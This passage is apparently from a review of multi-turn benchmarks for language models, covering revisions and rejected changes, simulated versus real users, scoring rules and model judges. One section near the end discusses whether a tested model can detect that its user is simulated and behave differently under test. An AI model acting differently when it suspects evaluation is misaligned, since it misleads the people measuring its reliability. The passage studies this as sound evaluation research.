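| 2 | 41.5 | 27.1 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 40.1 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 39.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 |

Four blocks of questions lowered the score by 8.1 points, and four rejections lowered it by 20.8. About three-quarters of the 20.8-point drop came with the first rejection. After that, scores fell at similar rates in both conditions. One rejected change is therefore enough to expose the weakness in these models, and adding more mainly measures the effect of a longer conversation.

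### Old values in wrong answers

In one conversation, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and both complete 20 tasks. The user suggests raising Jairus's pay to $0.90 and then rejects the idea, so Jairus earns $6 more than Jenny. GPT-5.6 Luna used the rejected $0.90 rate and answered $8. In a budgeting problem, Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake and kept a car payment at 20% of a paycheck after the user had accepted 21%.

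Chen and colleagues looked for rejected or replaced values in tasks that ten models had solved in the original conversation but failed after a change. The rejected value appeared in 446 of 748 failures after a rejection (59.6%). The replaced value appeared in 201 of 649 failures after an acceptance (31.0%).

These figures don't show that the old value caused each error. The search covered the whole reply, including explanations, so it would also count a reply that mentioned the rejected value only to dismiss it. Chen and colleagues don't report how often correct replies contain the same values, so there is no baseline for comparison.

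Many of the failures may also be ordinary variation between runs, since each model had only one conversation per version of a task. The published totals imply that 345 tasks failed in the original conversation but succeeded after a rejection, and 442 did so after an acceptance. Counting how many of the originally solved tasks fail in the neutral conversation would show how much variation to expect without any change.

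### Why five models score 42% on databases

Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 4 26B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks in the original conversation. They solved between 99 and 106 when each task was given as a single message. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, solved 43 in conversation. Such similar scores from such different models may be caused by something the tests share, such as the shards, the simulated user or the scoring rule.

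The paper's appendices don't identify the cause of the loss, but they help narrow the possibilities. One possible cause is the simulated user. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* reports that a similar user simulator sometimes changed or dropped details when it reworded shards. In Intent-Eval, an inspection of 500 conversations found that 33 of 2,317 messages failed to deliver their shard's content. Even if each of the 33 was in a different database conversation, they would have affected only 26% of the 125 database conversations inspected, and the five models lost about 52 points. If the inspected conversations are typical, the simulated user can't explain the whole loss.

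Scoring only the last reply may also lower the scores. A model might write the correct query early and then respond to the user's final detail with a short explanation, which the verifier would mark wrong. But this rule is unlikely to be the only cause, because Laban and Hayashi accepted a correct answer at any turn and the 15 models they tested still scored only 22% to 51% on database conversations.

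The command scores also look odd. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the eight models on single messages, scored highest in the original conversations, at 55.8%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 37.5%. Some models may have scored low because they replied with only the newest command when the verifier requires all of them.

Training results show that most of these tasks are solvable. Chen and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 4 26B that saw the conversation to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy that saw the complete current request. The trained copy's score in the original conversation rose from 42.1% to 64.5% on databases and from 40.4% to 82.7% on commands. The training may have taught the model to track requirements, to end with a complete answer, or both.

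A good next step would be to check whether the five models solved the same 45 tasks. If they did, someone should read the other 62 conversations. The designer could also end every version with a request for the complete query and see whether the scores rise. Until someone runs these checks, the low database and command scores are weak evidence of how often models lose track of a user. They may also understate the effect of a rejection, because a rejection can't lower a model's score on a task it already fails without one.

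### Revisions that end at the source task's values

Tack and colleagues have the user first give an invented value, then correct it to the one in the source task. In Intent-Eval, accepted changes replace the source task's value with a different one, so the task needs a new answer.

The direction of a revision matters because the source tasks are public, and a model may have seen them and their answers in training. In the onion task, the chef buys four 50-pound bags at $1.50 a pound, which comes to $300. Two bags would cost $150. Suppose a model has memorised $300. If the user starts with two bags and corrects this to four, the model gets the right answer without following the correction. If the user starts with four and changes to two, the model gets it wrong and appears to have missed the revision.

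Giving the revised task directly in a single message tests for memorisation without a conversation, because a memorised answer to the original task is wrong there. The eight models averaged 91.7% on the original tasks and 90.9% on the directly revised ones, a difference of 29 answers out of 3,312. The models also did worse after rejected changes than after accepted ones, whereas memorisation would have helped with rejected changes because they keep the original answer. Memorised answers therefore probably had little effect on the averages.

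Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 99 of the 100 code tasks in the original conversation and 94 after a rejected name change, but only 44 after an accepted one. It solved 95 when the message stated the new name directly, so it could generally handle new names. But it solved only 68 in the neutral conversation, where the name stayed the same, so a tendency to keep using the old name can't be the only problem.

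A model might also fall back on a memorised answer only when a conversation has confused it, and the single message would not detect this. Running each revision in both directions would test for it. In the database task, one conversation would change the value from 30 to 32 and the other from 32 to 30, and both answers already have a verifier. If models do better when the conversation ends at the source value, and the two tasks are equally easy when stated directly, memorised answers are a likely reason.

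### Different histories with the same final request

*SpecPath* keeps the final request fixed and changes how the user arrives at it. Wu and colleagues took five programming tasks from real projects and wrote each request in several ways:

- **Direct:** state everything once.
- **Duplicate:** state it all, then repeat it.
- **Split:** give the requirements in separate messages.
- **Override:** ask for the old behaviour, then replace it.
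- **Cancellation:** add a temporary requirement, then withdraw it.

The agent starts work only after it has the whole history, and it always receives a fresh copy of the code, so code written for an abandoned requirement can't interfere. One control rewords the direct request, and the other adds neutral messages to match the length of the cancellation history.

Seven models, each run in two agent programs, succeeded 78.8% of the time on direct requests and 78.7% on average across the other four histories. They did slightly better on overrides (81.1%) and cancellations (80.3%) than on direct requests. These results differ from Intent-Eval's, perhaps because these agents never had to reply halfway through, though the models and tasks also differ.

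Wu and colleagues instead emphasise that, of 100 sets of runs in which the agent succeeded on the direct request, 35 included a failure on at least one of the other histories. The agent failed 19 times on duplicates, 13 on cancellations, 11 on splits and 8 on overrides. The researchers conclude that equal averages can hide sensitivity to how the user stated the request.

That conclusion needs another control, because agents' results vary even when they repeat an identical request. If an agent that succeeded once had a 10% chance of failing each later run, it would fail at least once in four more runs about 34% of the time, even if the history made no difference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this randomness and don't claim that revisions caused the failures. Running the direct request five times would show how many of the 35 to expect by chance.

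The researchers' check on the histories is worth copying. Two reviewers read each history without the answer key and listed the active requirements. They found four duplicate histories ambiguous because repeating some requirements could sound like dropping the rest, so the researchers rewrote those histories before testing any agents.

### Values that change hundreds of times

Psychologists use the term "proactive interference" when older information makes newer information harder to recall. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested language models for it with a long stream of updates. A typical stream has 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", and keeps assigning new words to each. At the end, the model must give the latest word for every category. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates grew, and still fell when the researchers kept the input length constant. Telling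 the models to forget earlier values helped very little.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the first or the latest value. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. When models got the latest value wrong, they gave an older value from the right category 56% of the time and almost never invented one.

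Wang and Sun found that larger models resist this better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no clear link with size. OpenAI's o1 had the best overall score for first values but ranked 35th for latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both.

Tests that replace a value 300 times are a poor guide to how models handle a single revision, because users don't change something like a restaurant booking that often. They show that the number of replaced values can affect performance separately from length, and a designer can vary that number while keeping the length fixed. The latest value is always correct in these streams, so a dialogue benchmark should include some rejected changes to catch models that simply use the last value mentioned.

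### Corrections made in speech

People who speak leave in mistakes that they could delete before sending if they were typing. *Audio MultiChallenge* tests how models handle spoken corrections, which it calls "voice editing". One speaker says "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six". Heeman and Allen, in *Detecting and Correcting Speech Repairs*, divide such corrections into the removed text ("four yuccas"), the editing term ("hmm no") and the resumed text ("six"). The model receives the old and new values within seconds of each other, with no chance to reply in between.

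The benchmark uses recordings of real people, who also change details from earlier turns. The last message usually asks for a summary or a new version that includes all the changes. A model judge checks the reply against a list of criteria, some of which require the reply to leave out what the user has withdrawn. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best on voice editing with 49.6%, and the average across all tested systems was 18.0%. The paper lists 83 of these conversations, but its percentages fit only 117, the number it gives for another category, so it has probably swapped the two counts.

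The people recording the conversations kept talking until GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro made a mistake, so the benchmark contains only cases that one of those models had already failed. These rates therefore don't estimate how often spoken corrections fail in ordinary use.

Synthetic speech can also change the difficulty of the test. The researchers transcribed the recordings and had a program read the transcripts aloud, which removed some of the hesitations. On voice editing, scores rose from 30.2% to 33.7% for models that reply in text but fell from 14.9% to 12.9% for those that reply in speech. A designer who wants to save money with synthetic voices should record some of the corrections with real speakers and compare the scores.

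## Producing the user's side of the conversation

There are four common methods of producing the conversation, and how much the tested model has to write along the way depends on the method. *SpecPath*'s agents replied only after the whole history, while the models in Intent-Eval answered every message.

| Method | What stays the same for every model | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
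| Scripted history | Everything before the scored reply | Writing the dialogues | The model's own early mistakes never appear |
| Scripted user turns with live replies | The user's words | Writing the messages, plus a model reply for every turn | A message may not fit the reply before it |
| Simulated user | The user's goal and facts | A second model, plus checks on what it writes | The user may leave out facts or be easier to deal with than a person |
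| Real people | The task they receive | Wages and time | People differ, so small samples are noisy |

### Scripted replies and scripted messages

Suppose the user in the restaurant example asks for a table on Friday at 7 pm without giving the number of guests. In a scripted history, the designer might write the assistant's first reply as "How many people?" and the user's answer as "Four, please." Most models would then get the booking right. Without the script, a model might have drafted a booking for two and kept that number in later replies. The scripted question may also make the model more likely to ask for the next missing detail, because its earlier replies already include a clarifying question.

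The designer can instead script the bad draft. This tests whether a model recovers from a mistake, but not how often it would make one. Scripted histories work best when the benchmark tests a single reply. For example, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) uses dialogues written by professional script writers and cuts them off at each turn for models to continue.

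If the designer scripts only the user's messages, the conversation includes the model's own early guesses, but later messages may not fit the model's replies. For example, the model might answer a request for a table at seven o'clock by asking what other time would suit if seven is full. The scripted reply "Four, please", meant as the number of people, would then look like a request for four o'clock, and a model that books a table for 16:00 would be marked wrong because of the script. "There will be four of us" would be clear whether the model had asked about the time or the party size. MT-Bench has one follow-up per question, so the writer has only one reply to anticipate, but a ten-turn conversation has nine.

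Even a well-worded script can't react to the mistakes a model makes during the conversation. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 16,000 sessions between people and agents, half from public datasets and half from private logs of a deployed assistant. It found that 36% of users' corrections came after the agent had used a tool, for example to run a command, and argues that a realistic user has to react to what the agent did.

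A benchmark can also compare scripted and live replies. *BayesBench* (2026) reveals the facts of a social dispute one at a time and asks the model after each whether someone was in the wrong. In the passive version, every earlier assistant reply is "Noted." In the active version, a simulated user presents the same facts in a live conversation but rewords them, so the two versions differ in the user's wording as well as the model's replies. Copying the simulated user's messages into the passive version would remove the difference in wording.

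### Auditing a simulated user

The sharding study simulates the user with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that can read all the shards and the conversation so far. Separate components, also running on GPT-4o-mini, sort each reply into one of seven kinds, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer, and extract the answer from the surrounding text so that the verifier can score it.

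Any of the three can make a mistake that looks like the tested model's fault. For instance, the user might drop a condition, or the program might extract the wrong lines of code. Laban and Hayashi checked several hundred conversations by hand and found such errors in under 5% of them, and errors that disadvantaged the tested model in under 2%.

If those conversations are typical, simulator errors lowered the scores by at most about two points. The models lost about 35 points on the four tasks with right or wrong answers, so the errors can't explain the drop. But if all the harmful errors fell in one of six equally large tasks, they could affect up to 12% of its conversations, and an overall error rate wouldn't show this. It is therefore better to report the audit task by task.

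Audits also need to report errors in a common unit. The share of conversations affected is more useful than the share of faulty messages, because one missing requirement is enough to make the final answer wrong. In Intent-Eval, the 33 faulty messages were only 1.4% of those inspected, but they could have affected up to 6.6% of the conversations.

A designer can keep some of the control of a script by fixing what the user does and leaving the wording to the simulator. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives every tested model the same planned moves. Before each message, the simulated user writes a short plan for getting from the model's last reply to the next move. To choose the simulator, five experts rated the realism of six candidates on ten scenarios without knowing which model was which. Planned moves would also work for revisions and task switches. A program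 could schedule the change of the booking to 8:30 pm for the fourth message, and the simulated user would word the request naturally.

### How simulated users differ from people

An audit of this kind checks whether the facts reached the model, but not whether a person would have delivered them the same way. Most simulated users are chat assistants instructed to play the user, and they tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of an airline and a shop. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

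The simulated customers wrote more and complained less than real ones. About 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. It was also polite more often, in 49% of its messages compared with 15% of people's. A simulator often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, where a person might mention a return and a first name.

Other comparisons show similar differences:

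- In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), real users gave 56% of their requirements in the first message, while two prompted assistants gave 70% to 77%.
- Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found that people wrote an average of 150 words per conversation in 1,000 real dialogues. Prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102 on the same tasks, and gave much more praise.
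- In the customer-service data of *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), real users wrote a median of 19 words over three turns, and simulated users 111 words over six.

The first difference matters most for a long-dialogue benchmark, because a user who reveals three-quarters of the task at once nearly turns the conversation back into a single-turn test. Limiting the simulator to one shard of the task per message prevents this, regardless of the simulator's style.

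Asking the simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably make it do so. Zhou and colleagues added their findings to the instructions for GPT-5-mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

#### Training a model to be the user

A different approach is to train a model on what real users wrote. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, predicts the user's next message instead of the assistant's. GPT-4o then attempted 65 coding and arithmetic tasks with different simulated users, ten times each. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

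Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but the simulator probably caused part of the drop. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the required information, while the two prompted simulators conveyed around 85%. It also invented requirements far more often, such as a rule that a function should be named "rabbit". If the verifier calls the function by its original name, a model that follows this instruction will fail.

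A newer version, UserLM-2.0, was also trained with rewards for conveying the task and for evading a detector of simulated users. Gul and colleagues call a simulated conversation valid if it passes a basic quality check, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the task and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors.

| Who plays the user | Valid conversations | Share of the task conveyed |
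|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 6.7% | 79.7% |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier trained simulator | 14.1% | 60.7% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 46.2% | 88.0% |
| Real users | 80.2% | 96.0% |

UserLM-2.0 is a large improvement, but with seven requirements its rate of valid conversations fell to 12.6%. The definition of a valid conversation is also too lenient for tasks with a single correct answer. A simulated user who gives four of five requirements meets the 80% threshold, but no model can reliably solve the task without the fifth. For these tasks, a prompted simulator that must deliver every shard is still the safer choice. If a designer uses a trained simulator, someone should check each conversation for missing or invented requirements before looking at its score, remove the invalid ones, and report how many they removed for each tested model.

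The choice of simulator can change the result even when the simulators are all prompted assistants. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o solved 67.0% of τ-bench's shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A gap that size could easily reverse a ranking of models tested with different simulators. Running a second simulator on part of the benchmark would show how much the scores depend on the choice of simulator.

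### When to pay for real people

Using real people is expensive. For *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 paid workers held 909 conversations with nine models about maths problems and documents the workers were writing. The conversations averaged more than 20 minutes and cost about $10,000 in total, or $11 each. The simulated conversations in the sharding study cost about 2.5 cents each.

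People also give noisier results. In 34 cases, two workers discussed the same maths problem with the same model, and in 35% of those pairs only one worker reached the correct answer. If a benchmark has only a few conversations per model, differences in scores may mostly reflect which people talked to which model.

Dou and colleagues tried to reproduce this variety by giving the simulator a profile of a particular worker, including what the worker understood and how they wrote. The correlation between the simulator's ratings of the models and people's ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. However, the profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was meant to match. The result shows that a simulator can imitate a known user fairly well, which is easier than predicting how new users will behave.

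Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five simulated runs. GPT-4o never succeeded in simulation on the hardest tasks, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it succeeded in three of the five simulated runs, or 60%, its success rate with those participants was 39.0%. These errors nearly cancelled out over all six levels, where the success rate was 45.2% with people and 50% in simulation.

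Some of the gap on the hardest tasks would have appeared with any user. With only five runs, some of those tasks probably looked hard by chance, and the same simulator might have succeeded on a sixth try. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that a test with one simulated user would miss.

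As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing models broadly with a simulator, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain and reporting whether the models' ranking stays the same. All three studies used paid participants, most of them acting on instructions, so even this check doesn't show how models perform with users who have problems of their own.

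### The dispute over users who never object

A simulated user may be harder to deal with than a person because it may not correct a wrong guess. If a model drafts a booking for two, most people who need a table for four would object, but the simulated user in the sharding study may go on to the next shard. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that this silence causes much of the loss in performance. On their account, guessing is reasonable because training rewards models for giving useful answers right away, and the model takes the guess as confirmed when the user carries on without complaint.

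They divide success into two parts:

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) · *P*(*I* | *C*)

Here *R* is the reply, *C* is the conversation, and *I* is what the user wants. The sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is the model's ability to do a task it has understood, and the second is its ability to work out the task from the conversation. Liu and colleagues claim that conversations damage only the second ability.

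To test this, they added a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the tested model to answer. The mediator followed general rules that another model had drawn from five examples of each kind of task. Each example paired a failed conversation with the single-turn request that had worked. These scores are averages over five runs of each of the four tasks with right or wrong answers.

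| Model | Single turn | Sharded | Sharded with mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

The paper gives GPT-5.2's single-turn average as 92.7, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. Liu and colleagues write that performance in the original sharding study degraded by a nearly constant 60%. The 60% figure appears to be the share of performance the models kept, since the published scores imply that they kept 61% and lost 39%. The models in the table above kept between 53% and 64%.

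The mediator clearly helps, but the experiment doesn't show that the user's silence was to blame. The user behaved the same way with and without the mediator, but the mediator gave the tested model a fresh request that left out the model's earlier answers. One of the mediator's rules was to ignore the assistant's replies. Laban and Hayashi's explanation, that models rely too much on their own early attempts, predicts the same improvement.

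The results are also hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' description of the problem as an information bottleneck, in which the conversation lacks details that the model needs. By the end of a sharded conversation, the user has normally revealed everything, and the mediator recovered more than half of the loss using the same text and a few general rules.

Laban and Hayashi already called their simulation idealised when they published it, because the user always eventually supplies enough information to solve the task and rarely does anything unexpected. They therefore think their results most likely underestimate the losses in real conversations. The higher success rates with simulated customers on τ-bench support this view, but those studies didn't vary whether the user corrects wrong guesses.

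A simulated user who never objects is too passive, because real users object fairly often. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to label users' replies to about 369,000 answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers. That figure includes answers that were right, so it doesn't measure how often users correct wrong ones.

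#### An experiment that would decide

The way to settle the dispute is to give the same tasks to a passive user and a correcting one. Each conversation would run until the model first assumes something that contradicts a shard the user hasn't revealed yet. The tester would then copy the conversation and continue it in three ways:

- The passive user reveals the next shard.
- The correcting user first writes "I didn't say it was for two", then reveals the same shard.
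- The neutral user first writes a harmless sentence of the same length, then reveals the same shard.

All three users would reveal the remaining shards in the same order. The correcting user must not give the right number early, because the users would then differ in when they give the model that information as well as in whether they object.

Suppose the model scores 90% on the single-turn version, 50% with the passive user, 52% with the neutral one and 75% with the correcting one. The objection would recover 23 of the 40 points lost with the passive user, and Liu and colleagues would be largely right. If the score with the correcting user were only 55%, the model would be repeating its guess even after the user had rejected it. A fourth copy, with the model's wrong draft removed, would show how much the draft alone lowers the score.

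### How long real conversations are and what happens in them

Most conversations with chat assistants are short. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.54 turns in WildChat. Length depends on the task. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), translation conversations averaged 1.35 turns, and requests for learning or advice ran longer.

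Sessions with agents tend to be longer than everyday chats. In Lv and colleagues' data, 75.9% of sessions had more than one user turn, and these multi-turn sessions had a median of 10 user turns and an average of 25.8. A 50-turn benchmark is therefore a poor model of everyday chat but a reasonable one for long agent sessions. Half of the sessions in the data came from one private source, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

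Jin and colleagues also had a model classify what users did after their first message. Of all user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations, 40.4% were new requests, including heavily reworded versions of the old one. Another 26.5% tried the same request again with feedback or more detail, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback. A realistic long conversation should therefore change topic mostly near the start and then spend many turns refining one piece of work.

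Users asked for corrections in 38.7% of the agent sessions that had more than one turn. Lv and colleagues counted corrections by searching for typical words, so they may have missed some and miscounted others.

These records are useful for setting the mix of revisions, switches and corrections, but they also reflect how good the models were. A user who gives up after two bad replies produces a short conversation, so a benchmark that matched the average length would omit the long conversations people might have had with a more reliable model.

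### Whether the model can tell that the user isn't real

The model being tested may also be able to tell that its user is simulated. Naous and colleagues ran the opening messages of real and simulated users through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It gave real messages an average 90% likelihood of being human, compared with 3% for GPT-4o playing the user and 80% for UserLM-8b. The newer trained simulator, UserLM-2.0, is still recognisable to a detector trained to spot it, which rated its conversations 9% likely to be real. The detectors trained for the various simulators rated real conversations 96% likely to be real on average.

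The tested model receives the same text, so it could in principle detect that no person wrote it. It might then respond more cautiously, for example by waiting for missing details instead of guessing, and the benchmark would overstate its reliability. The detector scores don't show that this happens, because detectors are trained specifically to recognize generated text. A chat model might not recognize it, or might recognize it and answer the same way.

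To check whether knowing about a test changes a model's scores, the tester can keep the conversation identical and add one sentence to the model's instructions. In half the runs, the sentence tells the model that the user is simulated and that this is a test, and in the other half it is a control sentence of the same length. This is cleaner than comparing simulated with human wording, because people also write less clearly, which could itself affect the scores. If the scores match, knowing about the test probably makes little difference on these tasks. If they differ, the tester can ask the model, in separate copies of the ordinary conversations, whether the user seems real. The answers show how often the model suspects a test without being told.

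## Scoring the replies and measuring consistency across runs

If a model gets a restaurant booking right in four replies but gives the old time in its final confirmation, the conversation can score anywhere from 0 to 100, depending on the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | Score | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply only | 0 | Cumulative tasks, where the last reply needs every requirement |
| Average of all replies | 80 | Standing instructions, which apply to many replies |
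| Lowest-scoring reply | 0 | Uses in which one mistake spoils the whole exchange |
| Best answer at any turn | 100 | Finding out whether the model can reach the answer at all |

### Last turn or every turn

Scoring only the last reply takes little grading, and on a cumulative task it misses little, because that reply has to combine everything the user wants. It works badly for standing instructions, because a model could break the 24-hour rule in the sixth reply, obey it in the tenth and get full marks. It is better to score these instructions in every reply where they apply and publish the results turn by turn, as *SEQUOR* does. Recall questions asked in a forked copy of the conversation should not count towards the average.

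Scoring a dialogue by its lowest-scoring reply, as MT-Bench-101 does, makes a test stricter as the dialogue gets longer. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each turn, independently of the others, it passes all of them 86% of the time in a three-turn dialogue, 60% in ten turns and 8% in fifty. The model is equally reliable at every turn, so designers can't use this rule to study the effect of length. Averaging the scores has the opposite weakness, since one disastrous reply in fifty lowers the score by only two points out of 100.

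### Last answer or best attempt

Because a conversation in the sharding study ends at the first correct answer, the tester never learns whether the model would have dropped that answer after the next message. The rule also gives the model several attempts in conversation, compared with one in the single-turn version. If each attempt has a chance *p* of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

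1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has a 30% chance of getting each attempt in conversation right (*p* = 30%), its chance of at least one correct answer is 51% with two independent attempts, 66% with three and 83% with five. If the same model solves the single-turn version 90% of the time, allowing five attempts would reduce its measured loss from 60 points to 7.

Real attempts help less than this because early ones lack information and later ones often repeat the same mistake. Models also don't attempt an answer at every turn. Handa and Azad, who use the same rule, found that 44% of replies in their sharded conversations with retrieval were attempts and 41% were clarifying questions. At that rate, a five-turn conversation contains about two attempts.

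The simplest remedy is to let every conversation run to the end and publish both the best and the last answer. The user's last message in every version should then ask for the complete answer, as the restaurant example does, so that a short closing remark isn't scored as a failure.

### Verifiers that check the outcome

A verifier can check what the model did and ignore the wording of the conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) compares the shop's or airline's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages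 contain "54.04" and "41.64".

This check works only if the task has one correct outcome. To find ambiguous tasks, Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4-turbo more than 40 times on every shopping task and examined those it rarely or never solved. When they later read 40 failed conversations by GPT-4o, they still found four caused by mistakes or ambiguities in the user's instructions. The check also misses some failures. An agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy, but the database ends up the same as if it had asked.

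A friendly closing message is weak evidence of success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 office and customer-service tasks and checked the final records for wrong, missing or extra changes. Many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes, so a tester who read only the last message could have passed them. For 30 tasks, the final message also had to meet yes-or-no criteria, such as keeping certain information confidential. Testers should separately count runs that stop because the agent has used up its tool calls.

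Text answers are harder to verify because equivalent answers, such as "half past eight" and "20:30", may share no words. To check whether this distorted their word-overlap scores, Handa and Azad rescored the conversations of three models using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, given the reference answer. On average, scores fell from the single-turn version to the conversation by 4.1 points when measured by word overlap and by 3.8 when measured by the judge. Wording therefore had little effect on the measured loss, but the check is worth repeating on any new set of answers.

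### Model judges and yes-or-no questions

Many requests have no single correct answer, so a human or a model has to judge the replies. MultiChallenge makes this easier for a model judge. It has 273 conversations, averaging five turns, and scores only the reply to the last message. For each conversation, a person writes a yes-or-no question that the judge can answer from that reply alone.

In one conversation, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. The judge only has to check whether any of the recipes contain nuts. It doesn't have to find the allergy in the conversation, so it can mark correctly even if it would have failed the test itself, and a longer conversation doesn't make its work harder. If a judge has to read the whole conversation, its own mistakes may increase with length and look like a decline in the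 tested model.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human raters 94% of the time when given these questions, but only 37% of the time when given the whole conversation and general criteria. The human raters passed only about 23% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. To agree only 37% of the time, the judge must have wrongly accepted at least 40% of all replies. The high failure rate also inflates the 94% figure, but agreement is still strong after correcting for chance. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published pass rates, is about 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

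When copying this method, it is safer to store the passing answer with each question, because the paper states that "yes" always means a pass, but a "yes" to the question about nuts means a failure. A reply with no recipes would also pass the nuts question. Adding another question, such as whether the reply gives at least one usable dessert recipe, would catch this.

#### Which conversations the benchmark leaves out

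Sirdeshmukh and colleagues withheld conversations whose questions were too difficult for the judge. This keeps the scoring accurate but limits the difficulty of the public benchmark, so models may score higher than they would on the full set.

Another selection rule has the opposite effect. MultiChallenge kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it, so those six couldn't average more than 50% on the replies used for selection. The rule therefore partly explains why all six scored below 50%. Models outside the six may also have an advantage, because the conversations weren't selected for making them fail. MultiChallenge is better for comparing later models than for estimating how often a model fails its users.

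#### Changing the judge and the questions

In February 2026, Scale AI, the company that runs MultiChallenge, revised 54 of the benchmark's conversations and replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports that the revisions tightened the yes-or-no questions and removed cases where more than one reply could reasonably pass. A fifth of the conversations needed revision, even though two layers of reviewers had approved every one before its release.

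Gupta and Siegel report that agreement with human raters rose by more than five points, but they don't give the starting figure. If that figure had been 94%, the new judge would be almost perfect, so the old judge had probably been doing worse on replies from newer models. The company changed the questions and the judge together, so a difference between old and new scores has at least two possible causes. A designer can separate them by keeping the original replies and scoring them with each combination of old and new questions and judges.

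### What people and model judges disagree about

The quality of a conversation is harder to judge than a simple question of fact. The UPHELD benchmark of Subasic and colleagues contains 800 fully rated dialogues, averaging about 11 turns each. At each turn, five people compared a model's continuation with the script writer's, without knowing which was which. They rated how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the continuation was reasonable.

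The researchers then measured how well automatic scores matched these ratings. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

| Automatic score | Correlation on content | Correlation on style |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Model judge, yes or no with an explanation | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Model judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Model judge, 1 to 5 with an explanation | 0.28 | 0.20 |
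| Similarity of meaning, calculated from embeddings | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, worked better than any of the model judges. Asking a judge to explain its score mostly made the match worse. The paper uses different correlation measures for different kinds of score, so small differences in the table mean little.

Subasic and colleagues conclude that model judges are weak evaluators of long conversations. But they describe their judges as reference-free, meaning the judges scored each reply without comparing it with the writer's version, whereas the human raters scored that comparison. A reply can be excellent and still differ from the writer's, so some of the disagreement probably arises because the judges and the human raters were rating different things.

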